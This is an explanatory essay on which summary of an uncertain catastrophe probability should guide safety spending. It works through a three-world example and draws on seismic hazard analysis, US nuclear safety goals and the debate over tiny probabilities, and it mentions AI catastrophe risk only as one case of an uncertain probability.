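# Mean, median or share of safe worlds: which summary of an uncertain catastrophe risk should guide safety spending

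## What it means to be uncertain about a probability

In risk analysis and decision theory, a probability can itself be uncertain. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from the records of many houses, but nobody has such records for an engineered pandemic, runaway climate change or a loss of human control over advanced AI systems. People who study these dangers often cannot give a probability to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. They have a range of candidate figures, some more believable than others, but a government or foundation deciding how much to spend on prevention will usually ask for a single figure.

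Risk here means the probability that a given catastrophe happens in a stated period, though engineers often use the word more broadly to include the size of the damage. The same state of belief about a risk can be summarized as a mean of about 5%, a median of 0.1%, or a 60% chance that the risk is negligible. All three summaries can be correct, but the mean seems to justify a large safety budget and the other two a small one.

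### Three possible worlds

Suppose a planner is unsure how likely a catastrophe is this century. She considers three possible worlds, each with a definite level of risk. Her credence, or degree of belief, is 60% that the risk is 0.1%, 30% that it is 2% and 10% that it is 40%. These credences form a distribution over the risk.

| Credence | Risk | Credence × risk | Log₁₀ of risk | Odds | Log₁₀ of odds |
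|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% | −3.0000 | 0.0010 | −2.9996 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.60% | −1.6990 | 0.0204 | −1.6902 |
| 10% | 40% | 4.00% | −0.3979 | 0.6667 | −0.1761 |
| Sum or weighted average | | 4.66% | −2.3495 | | −2.3244 |

The mean risk, or arithmetic mean, is the sum of the third column: 0.06% + 0.60% + 4.00% = 4.66%. None of the three worlds has a risk of 4.66%. The 40% world contributes 4 of the 4.66 percentage points, or about 86%, although the planner thinks that world is unlikely.

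The median risk is the value that the risk is equally likely to be above or below. No value splits the credence in these three worlds exactly in half, so we add up the credence from the lowest risk upward and take the first risk at which the total reaches 50%. The 0.1% world has 60% of the credence, so the median is 0.1%. Other percentiles work the same way. The total is only 90% after the 2% world, so the 95th percentile is 40%.

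A geometric mean averages the logarithms of values instead of the values. The average logarithm of the three risks is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−1.6990) + 0.1 × (−0.3979) = −2.3495, and 10 to that power is 0.00447, so the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.45%. Awkwardly, the same calculation for the chance of *no* catastrophe gives 94.39%, and the two results add up to less than 100%.

Using odds removes this defect. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 40% risk has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. The average logarithm of the odds is −2.3244, which corresponds to a geometric mean of odds of 0.00474. Dividing this by 1.00474 converts it to a probability of 0.47%. The result barely differs from the geometric mean of probabilities here because most of the credence is on small risks, for which odds and probabilities are nearly equal.

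The fraction of safe worlds is the total credence on worlds whose risk is below some threshold. The fraction is 60% with a threshold of 1%, 90% with a threshold of 3%, and zero with a threshold of 0.05%, so it means little without a stated threshold.

### What the distribution can be about

The planner's three values might be candidate values of a physical frequency. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, based their account of risk on this reading and took many of their examples from nuclear power. They defined a frequency as the result of repeated trials, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment, and a probability as a number that expresses a state of knowledge. They used a lottery to set the scale for probability. A person gives an event a probability of 0.632 if they are as confident of it as they are of drawing a number no higher than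 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

One of Kaplan and Garrick's examples is the turbine trip, in which a power plant's turbine shuts down. If one plant ran for millions of years, its frequency of trips per year would be a definite number, but nobody knows that number. Engineers do know the turbine's design, the record of similar plants and a few years of this plant's own record. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines this information into a curve that shows how believable each possible frequency is. On this reading, the 40% world is one where 400 out of 1,000 repetitions of the century would end in catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick thought the whole curve was worth keeping because "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. They also noted that the curve's average equals the probability of the event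 on the next trial, and the argument for the mean relies on this equality.

Uncertainty about a probability can also come from not knowing which model is right. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is about which numbers to put into a model, from structural uncertainty, which is about whether the model has the right form. His own model treats an AI catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all occur. One step is that safe systems prove much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. A person can be unsure of the probability of every step and also doubt that the catastrophe would come about through those steps at all. A range produced by varying only the inputs will tend to be too narrow because it leaves out the second doubt.

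The spread can also come from disagreement. Bates took his inputs from a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. A spread of opinions across people differs from one person's uncertainty, and the difference affects how to average them. A planner who has read three experts may well hold a distribution that resembles a tally of their answers, but she still has to decide how much to trust each expert.

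### Chance, ignorance and the "true" probability

All of these cases involve two kinds of uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that philosophers call uncertainty that comes from randomness *aleatory* and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter shows how easily the first becomes the second. He describes flipping a coin in front of an audience, who put the probability of heads at one half. He then looks at the coin, covers it and asks again. Most people grudgingly repeat their answer, although the coin has landed and they are uncertain only because they haven't seen it.

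In the three-world example, the 60%, 30% and 10% express the planner's ignorance of which world she is in. Spiegelhalter denies that most events have an objective probability, which counts against reading the 0.1%, 2% and 40% as the true chances of catastrophe in each world. A forecaster's temperature can be checked against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. He allows something close to an objective probability for dice, roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. For weather, economics and catastrophe models, he thinks it makes no sense to treat our judgments as estimates of a true value.

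He draws on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who opened his *Theory of Probability* with the words "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, points out that de Finetti rejected only the belief that probabilities are properties of things, as mass and temperature are. For de Finetti, probabilities were degrees of belief, and the rules of probability were the conditions for holding such beliefs coherently.

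De Finetti also proved a theorem that explains why talking about unknown chances works so well in practice. Suppose someone faces a series of events and thinks their order is irrelevant, so that she considers heads-tails-tails as probable as tails-tails-heads. Her beliefs then have the same mathematical form as those of a person who thinks every event has the same fixed but unknown chance and holds a distribution over it. The theorem requires a series of events, so it is hard to apply to a unique catastrophe. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a paper on combining expert judgments, recommends asking experts directly for the probability of a one-off event. Asking how often the event would occur across many similar occasions often makes no sense, because no one can imagine a suitable set of such occasions.

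The three-world example can describe a catastrophe that can happen only once, on a reading that the computer scientist Judea Pearl takes from de Finetti. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one minted in the basement of a crooked gambler. Most people would give both a 50% chance of heads but feel less sure about the gambler's coin, because they can think of facts about it that might well be true and would change their answer. They might, for example, have 80% credence that it is fair, 10% that it lands heads with probability 0.6, and 10% that it lands heads with probability 0.4, which still averages to 0.5. On this account, being unsure of a probability means knowing of such possible facts. The planner's worlds can be read the same way. The 40% world is then a set of facts that would bring her to a probability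 of 40% if she learned them, and she need not believe in a hidden coin.

A drawback of this reading, which de Finetti saw and Pearl repeats, is that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any distribution around the same probability. If the planner sorts worlds by a fact that fully determines whether catastrophe occurs, she has 4.66% credence in worlds where it is certain and 95.34% in worlds where it is impossible. The mean is still 4.66%, but the median drops to zero, the 95th percentile drops from 40% to zero, and the share of safe worlds rises from 60% to 95.34%. If she draws no distinctions, she has one world with a risk of 4.66% and no safe worlds.

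Pearl tries to limit this freedom by considering causes of the event but not its consequences. For example, a hidden bell that rings whenever a coin lands heads makes nobody less sure that the chance of heads is 50%. He also leaves out details too fine for people to ordinarily discover, such as the exact spin of the coin. These limits match how people talk about coins. But for a catastrophe with many half-understood causes, they still leave analysts considerable choice about which causes to consider, so two analysts with the same overall probability could in good faith report very different medians.

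Some people will not go even this far, because they see no basis for the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a person who thinks there is a correct probability but does not know it from one whose belief is itself indeterminate. A set of probabilities without weights suits the second person's belief. Someone who accepted the values 0.1%, 2% and 40% but rejected the 60/30/10 weights could report the lowest and highest values but could not calculate any of the averages.

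*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a related notation for AI risk and illustrates it with a six-sided die. One face is known to have stars, two are known not to, and the other three are unknown. The evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6 that stars will come up, while their "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap measures ignorance about the three unknown faces. Economists call uncertainty about which probability is right *ambiguity*.

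### Why the summaries drift apart

If the planner were unsure only whether the risk was 4% or 5%, her summaries would all lie between those figures and the choice among them would hardly matter. The summaries diverge when the possible risks differ by orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase from 0.1% takes the risk to 10%, adding 9.9 percentage points, while a hundredfold decrease takes it to 0.001%, subtracting less than a tenth of a point. If she thinks the two errors are equally likely, her distribution is balanced in ratios but badly lopsided in percentage points. The arithmetic mean averages percentage points, so the possible increase raises it far more than the possible decrease lowers it.

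The lognormal distribution is the standard model of this kind of doubt. A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the curve has its centre at m and a standard deviation of s, which measures its width, then half of the logarithms lie below m. Half of the risks therefore lie below exp(m), which is both the median and the geometric mean of the probabilities. The mean is exp(m + s²/2), larger than the median by a factor of exp(s²/2). *Distributions of the Mean for Lognormally Distributed Data* notes that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a quantity's logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of its average. The mean is therefore never below the geometric mean, whatever the distribution.

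Because s enters as a square, the gap grows very fast. Take a median risk of 0.1% and three degrees of doubt, each stated as the range that holds the middle 90% of the credence:

| Middle 90% of credence | s | Median | Mean by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033% to 0.3% | 0.67 | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| 0.01% to 1% | 1.40 | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.001% to 10% | 2.80 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the median estimate of a probability stays fixed, uncertainty by a factor of three in either direction raises the mean by a quarter, and uncertainty by a factor of a hundred multiplies it by fifty.

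The last row needs a correction because a lognormal quantity has no upper limit, while a probability cannot exceed 1. About 0.7% of the credence in that row falls on impossible values. If the analyst discards that part and rescales the rest, the mean drops from 5.0% to 1.9%. If she moves it to a probability of exactly 1, the mean drops to 2.5%. The median hardly changes in either case. Correcting less than 1% of the credence therefore lowers the mean by half or more, and that is the part of the curve anyone is likely to know least about. Analysts can avoid the cutoff by drawing the bell curve over the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but that distribution has no simple formula for its mean.

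Engineers face the same problem in ordinary work. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written for aerospace analysts, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring give the example of a contractor who reports that a component fails 50 times per million hours. The analyst has to add a margin of uncertainty, here a factor of nine either way, but must first decide whether 50 is the median or the mean. If it is the median, the mean is 122 failures per million hours, whereas if it is the mean, the median is only about 20. In a hypothetical comparison between an established design and a new one with built-in backups, they found that this choice could decide which design looked safer.

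### What a spending decision needs

Expected utility theory is the usual starting point for choices of this kind. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and it need not be proportional to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Daniel Bernoulli's example from 1738, in which paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if one takes that option. Expected value is the same sum for any measure of value, such as dollars or lives.

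The encyclopedia's main example is a walker who has an umbrella and faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home. A planner likewise needs to measure *how much* worse a catastrophe is than the cost of preventing it.

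She also needs to know what her money would change. Kaplan and Garrick argued that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the other options and their costs and benefits. There is no reason to spend money on reducing a large risk that nobody can reduce, and a small risk may be worth removing if the remedy is cheap. Her budget should therefore depend on the marginal risk reduction, which is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the next unit of spending buys. This reduction may differ from world to world, and she may be able to learn more about which world she is in before she commits the money.

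Suppose, for simplicity, that a programme would remove a tenth of the risk whichever world is real. It would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points in the 0.1% world, 0.2 points in the 2% world and 4 points in the 40% world. The planner has to weigh the programme's single price against these three possible benefits, knowing only that her credences in the three worlds are 60%, 30% and 10%.

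## Why expected value points to the mean

The planner can calculate the programme's expected benefit by weighting its three possible benefits by her credences: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.466 percentage points. This is a tenth of her mean risk of 4.66%. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth $1 trillion to her, she should pay up to $4.66 billion. A tenth of the median risk is 0.01 points, which would make the programme worth $100 million. At a price of $1 billion, she would buy it if she used the mean but not if she used the median.

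She can check the answer world by world. At that price, she loses $0.9 billion on the programme in the 0.1% world, gains $1 billion in the 2% world and gains $39 billion in the 40% world. Weighted by her credences, her expected gain is $3.66 billion. She is probably in the 0.1% world, where most of the money is wasted, but the possible gains in the other two worlds are large enough to make up for that.

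### The premises

Four premises lead from the planner's distribution to its mean, and critics of the conclusion reject different ones.

The argument starts with the law of total probability. Suppose a set of worlds covers every possibility and no two of them overlap. The probability of catastrophe is then the sum, over all worlds, of the risk in each world times the credence in that world. In symbols, P(catastrophe) = Σ P(w) × p(w) = E[p], where P(w) is the credence in world w, p(w) is the risk in that world, and E[p] is the mean risk. Nobody disputes the theorem, but it requires a single set of credences, so people who hold a set of probabilities without weights can reject the argument at this step.

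The second premise concerns compound lotteries, whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries. The planner faces one in which the first stage settles which world she is in and the second settles whether catastrophe strikes. Under the premise, she should treat it exactly like a simple lottery with a 4.66% chance of catastrophe. The theorem shows that the two lotteries have the same overall probability of catastrophe, but someone could still dislike the two-stage version for the extra doubt in it. Some defenders of ambiguity aversion reject the premise for that reason.

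The third premise is that she should rank her options by expected utility. The fourth is that only two outcomes matter, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and that each has the same utility in every world. Let u₀ be the utility of no catastrophe and u₁ the utility of catastrophe. In a world with risk p, her expected utility is u₀ − p(u₀ − u₁). This is linear in p, so its average over the worlds is u₀ − E[p](u₀ − u₁). For a one-off event with a fixed loss, two distributions of p with the same mean are therefore worth the same to her, even if their medians and spreads differ. If the catastrophe were also worse in the riskier worlds, she would have to average the product of risk and loss instead.

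Two well-known theorems derive expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a person choosing among acts, each of which has some consequence in every possible state of the world. He required her to be able to rank any two acts, and to do so consistently. He also required the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. With some more technical axioms, these conditions imply that she acts as if she had one probability for every event and one utility for every consequence. Savage considered giving people probabilities of probabilities, but pointed out that their average would then serve as an ordinary probability.

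Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) fits the three-world example more closely. They imagined a horse race with unknown chances and a roulette wheel with known chances. Each option gives its owner a roulette ticket that depends on which horse wins. The planner's worlds correspond to the horses, and the risk within each world corresponds to the wheel. Anscombe and Aumann's main axiom, independence, is that if she prefers option A to option B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and any third option C to a coin flip between B and C. They also assumed that she does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race, and the straight-line formula follows. Theorists who model ambiguity aversion in this setup usually weaken independence.

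People who are averse to risk also object to expected value, but their objection does not support using the median. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives the case of an official who must respond to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second, although the expected number saved is lower. Expected utility theory can allow this choice if each additional life saved adds a little less utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further and gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes, which means abandoning the sure-thing principle. But when there are only two outcomes, both approaches still start from the overall probability of the bad one. A risk-averse planner may well pay more than $4.66 billion for the programme,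 but she would still use the 4.66% probability to work out how much more.

Zhao defends risk neutrality by considering a long series of decisions. If officials faced the disease case 100 times independently, gambling every time would have a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always choosing the safe response, so nearly everyone would prefer gambling as a policy. This reasoning is weaker for a catastrophe so large that no later decision could make up for it.

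### A bet with a 1% or 49% chance of winning

A critic of Bates's essay on AI risk used two coins to show how other averages can mislead. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks both are equally likely. She wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and she needs a 20% chance to break even.

| Summary of the chance of winning | Value | Expected gain if she acts on it |
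|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | +$5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.0% | −$11 |
| Median, by the rule used for the three worlds | 1% | −$19 |

The odds of winning are 1/99 in one case and 49/51 in the other. Their geometric mean is 0.0985, which converts to a probability of 9.0%, so a player who used it would refuse the bet.

She would be wrong to refuse. Coin B is equally likely to favour heads or tails by the same amount, so she should give it a 50% chance of heads. That makes the bet no different from one on two fair coins. If 1,000 people each played once with a fresh pair of coins, about 250 would win $80 and 750 would lose $20, so together they would gain about $5,000.

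Another problem with the geometric mean is that its result depends on the order of the calculation. For coin B alone, the two possible odds of heads are 1/49 and 49. Their geometric mean is 1, or a probability of 50%, and multiplying by coin A's 50% gives 25%. If the player multiplies by coin A's 50% before averaging, she gets 9.0%. The arithmetic mean is 25% in either order.

The critic accepted using geometric means to combine several people's forecasts, which is a separate problem, and objected only to betting on the result. Bates conceded the coin example but replied that acting on any single figure discards information a funder could use. This reply challenges the fourth premise more than the arithmetic.

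### Earthquake engineers and fractiles

Engineers argued over the same choice when designing dams and nuclear plants. A seismic hazard curve shows how often, per year, the ground at a site will shake harder than any given level. Nobody knows the right curve, so analysts build a logic tree. Each branch combines one set of models and parameter values and produces its own curve. Experts give the branches weights that add up to one. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, explain that the mean curve comes from the law of total probability. At each level of shaking, the analyst multiplies every branch's frequency by its weight and adds up the results. The alternative is to take a fractile, or percentile, of those frequencies at each level.

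Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for fractiles in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2005). For the very rare shaking that matters at a nuclear site, a few extreme branches can pull the mean curve far above most of the others. A fractile lets the owner or regulator choose openly how much confidence to demand. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), McGuire, Cornell and Toro replied that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs a single curve, citing modern interpretations of probability and precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Roger Musson agreed with them in *Against Fractiles* (2005). On this view, the mean curve gives the probability of strong shaking in light of everything the analysts know, while a fractile describes only how far their models disagree.

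The best evidence for using the mean is an example from the National Academies. One analyst treats earthquakes around a site as occurring at random over a wide area. Another models an uncertain number of individual faults, each with an uncertain position, length and state of stress. Since both know very little about the faults, their mean curves are about the same. But the second analyst has turned much of the randomness into uncertainty about models, so her fractile curves are very different from his. Pearl's clever choice of contingencies had the same effect on the median in the previous section. A safety standard based on a fractile would therefore depend partly on how much detail the analyst chose to include.

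Advocates of fractiles have a better point about the weights. Zanetti and colleagues note that the law of total probability requires branches that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. Published models often share assumptions, and nobody thinks they cover every possibility. Experts also disagree about what a weight means. It might be the probability that a model is correct, that it is the best one available, as Bommer proposed in 2012, or that it is the one analysts should use, as Musson proposed the same year. Only the first meaning clearly fits the law. However, a fractile adds up the same weights, so it has the same defect. The choice of fractile can also change the result greatly. In the three-world example, the 85th percentile is 2% and the 95th is 40%.

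The mean also depends on how fully analysts account for their uncertainty. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that leaving some of it out can bias the mean hazard. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty hazard studies of individual sites and used the ratio of the mean to the median as one measure of the uncertainty in each.

Building codes also use percentiles to limit the shaking that designers must allow for. According to Bradley (2025), in *Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits*, the US standard sets this cap at the 84th percentile of shaking from a chosen large earthquake on a known fault. Bradley objects that nobody knows how likely shaking above such a cap is. He points to three earthquakes near Christchurch in 2010 and 2011 that exceeded the shaking the city's ordinary buildings were designed for, a level expected once in 500 years. None of the three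 came from a fault in the hazard model, so an analysis of known faults would have missed them. A percentile of one scenario is not enough to calculate an expected loss, which requires the probabilities of all the scenarios.

### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose the mean in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the choice to 1980, when its advisory committee on reactor safety drafted trial limits. The committee expected large uncertainties and large differences between independent estimates of the same risk. It set its limits on expected values partly because a weighted average reflects some of that uncertainty. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, also stated its proposed limits as means in 1981, and added that looser limits would suit more conservative estimates.

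The 1986 policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The Commission adopted mean estimates for testing both objectives, but added that using a mean does not remove the need to quantify and understand the uncertainties behind it.

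Later guidance extended the use of the mean to accidents inside the plant. Draft guidance described by the NRC (1997) set baselines of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material, which regulators were to compare with mean estimates. Plants above a baseline could propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. If the risk estimate has a lognormal distribution, greater uncertainty raises the mean even when the median stays the same. A plant with a median estimate of core damage of one in 100,000 per year would be below the baseline if the uncertainty were a factor of ten either way, but above it if the uncertainty were a factor of a hundred, because the mean would then be about fifty times the median.

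The NRC has never relied on the mean alone. Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the goals dealt with uncertainty only implicitly, by using the mean, and that staff wanted the policy to state that safety decisions must account for every type of uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues later wrote guidance for the NRC on how to do this. The 2018 version of the NRC's guide for changes to existing plants still bases its numerical limits on core damage and large early releases. It also requires several independent layers of protection and forbids owners to justify the balance between those layers by risk calculations alone, because some failures are unforeseen.

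The rules for new reactors are less settled. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that under Part 53, the new framework, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" acceptable to the NRC. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the rule refers to the two objectives from 1986 without writing them into law, and so sets no single standard of acceptable safety. In August, the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide to such metrics, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

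### Small credences in extreme cases

Abrahamson and Bommer's worry about extreme branches applies to the planner too. If she moved 5 points of credence from the 40% world to the 0.1% world, her mean risk would drop from 4.66% to 2.67%. Moving 5 points the other way would raise it to 6.66%. Her median would stay at 0.1% in both cases. A budget based on the mean therefore depends heavily on whether she gives the worst world 5%, 10% or 15% credence, and she may have little evidence to decide between them.

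That is a good reason to study the worst world more closely, but not to switch to the median. Most of the expected loss lies in that world, so an error about it matters a great deal. But the median can be very sensitive to small changes in credence. If the planner had 51% credence in the 0.1% world and 39% in the 2% world, moving two percentage points from the first to the second would raise her median from 0.1% to 2%, while her mean would rise only from 4.83% to 4.87%.

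The problem is hardest when an expert calculation puts the risk close to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

By the law of total probability, the probability of catastrophe is an average over two cases, one where the argument behind a risk estimate is sound and one where it is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Her probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.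 The median of her distribution over the risk, and even the 99th percentile, would still be one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues offer evidence that one flaw in a thousand is optimistic. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is adequate, the probability that the whole argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), assuming that slips in calculation are independent of the rest. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model, which left out the reactions of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8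 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

Their main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York examined the risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, and put it below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to bound. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays, but even if such disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the gap after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for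 it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the total risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the report's example, lowering that figure from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the value should be. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people at stake. To stay within that limit, even with only one chance in 10,000 of a flaw in the safety case, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

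They also answered the complaint that doubt can lower a risk as easily as raise it. Doubting a report that puts the risk at 99.9999% does lower the probability. But doubting a report that puts it at one in a billion raises the probability, because almost any alternative is higher. Independent arguments reduce this doubt. The collider's safety case on black holes had three layers. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate should keep an electric charge, which would have made natural ones destructive too. The third was that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. All three would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. Adding independent arguments like these lowers the mean risk more than adding another decimal place to the original calculation.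 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If small chances of error can matter this much, a planner who follows expected value may seem to be at the mercy of any story with large enough stakes. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Zhao illustrates it with an eccentric donor who will either vaccinate ten children for certain or flip a coin until it lands tails, vaccinating one child if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. In a country with about ten million children the coin offers an expected 12.5 vaccinations, so it wins on expected value. But 15 times out of 16 it would help eight children or fewer. A run of heads with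 a chance of one in several million adds as much to the expected value as the first toss does. (With no limit on the number of children, the expected value is infinite.)

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends treating extremely small probabilities as zero. The Comte de Buffon proposed this in the 18th century, with a threshold of one in 10,000. The main difficulty is that any possibility can be divided into versions that each have a tiny probability. The planner could split her 40% world into a million equally likely versions, each with a credence of one in ten million. If she ignored every version, she would ignore the whole world, so she needs a rule for which divisions count.

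Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), show that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous gains has a consequence that is hard to accept. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with 99.9% of that chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of any extra life is about two in 10²². Accepting every swap is reckless, but stopping means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts the reckless conclusion, arguing that people who reject it can end up making choices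 that depend on how well life went in remote times and places they cannot affect.

No answer to this puzzle has won general agreement, but the planner can use her mean without one. Fanaticism requires stakes that keep growing as the probability shrinks, and her loss is fixed at $1 trillion. She would therefore spend at most $1 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. Her mean risk and her 10% credence in the worst world are both far larger than the tiny probabilities that raise the puzzle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on warnings about AI, dismisses the objection because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny too.

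Tiny probabilities can still arise when the risk is large, because one donor may change it only slightly. A gift that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a billion is worth $1,000 by the planner's figures. A donor who treats one in a billion as zero would not give even a dollar. If ten million donors reasoned that way, they would together pass up a reduction of one percentage point, worth $10 billion.

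## When the mean risk is not enough

The programme that removed a tenth of the risk in every world cut the planner's mean risk of 4.66% by a tenth. Few safety measures work so evenly, so even a planner who accepts the argument for expected value needs information that the mean doesn't include. She needs to know in which worlds a measure works, and she may also need to know whether the danger will recur and whether she can find out more before she pays.

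### Paying for a fall in risk

Let k be the fraction of the risk that a measure removes. Like the risk p, it can differ from world to world. The measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by pk in each world, so the expected fall is the average of that product:

E[pk] = E[p]E[k] + Cov(p,k).

The last term, the covariance of p and k, is positive if the measure tends to remove a larger share of the risk in more dangerous worlds, negative if it tends to do so in safer ones, and zero if k is the same in every world. The table applies the formula to three measures. Its three middle columns are in percentage points. As before, avoiding the catastrophe is worth $1 trillion.

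| Measure | Average k | E[p]E[k] | Cov(p,k) | Expected fall in risk | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk in every world | 50% | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 | $23.3 billion |
| Remove all risk in the 0.1% and 2% worlds | 90% | 4.19 | −3.53 | 0.66 | $6.6 billion |
| Halve the risk in the 40% world only | 5% | 0.23 | +1.77 | 2.00 | $20 billion |

The planner has 90% credence that removing all the risk in the two safer worlds would make her completely safe, but those worlds account for only 0.66 points of her mean risk. Halving the 40% risk is worth three times as much, even though she has 90% credence that it would achieve nothing. If she ignored the covariance, she would pay up to $41.9 billion to remove all the risk in the safer worlds and only $2.3 billion to halve the worst risk.

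The sign of the covariance depends on why the dangerous world is dangerous. If the risk there is high because the problem is hard, many remedies will probably fail for the same reason, and the covariance will be negative. If the risk is high because nobody has taken obvious precautions, cheap measures will do the most good there, and the covariance will be positive.

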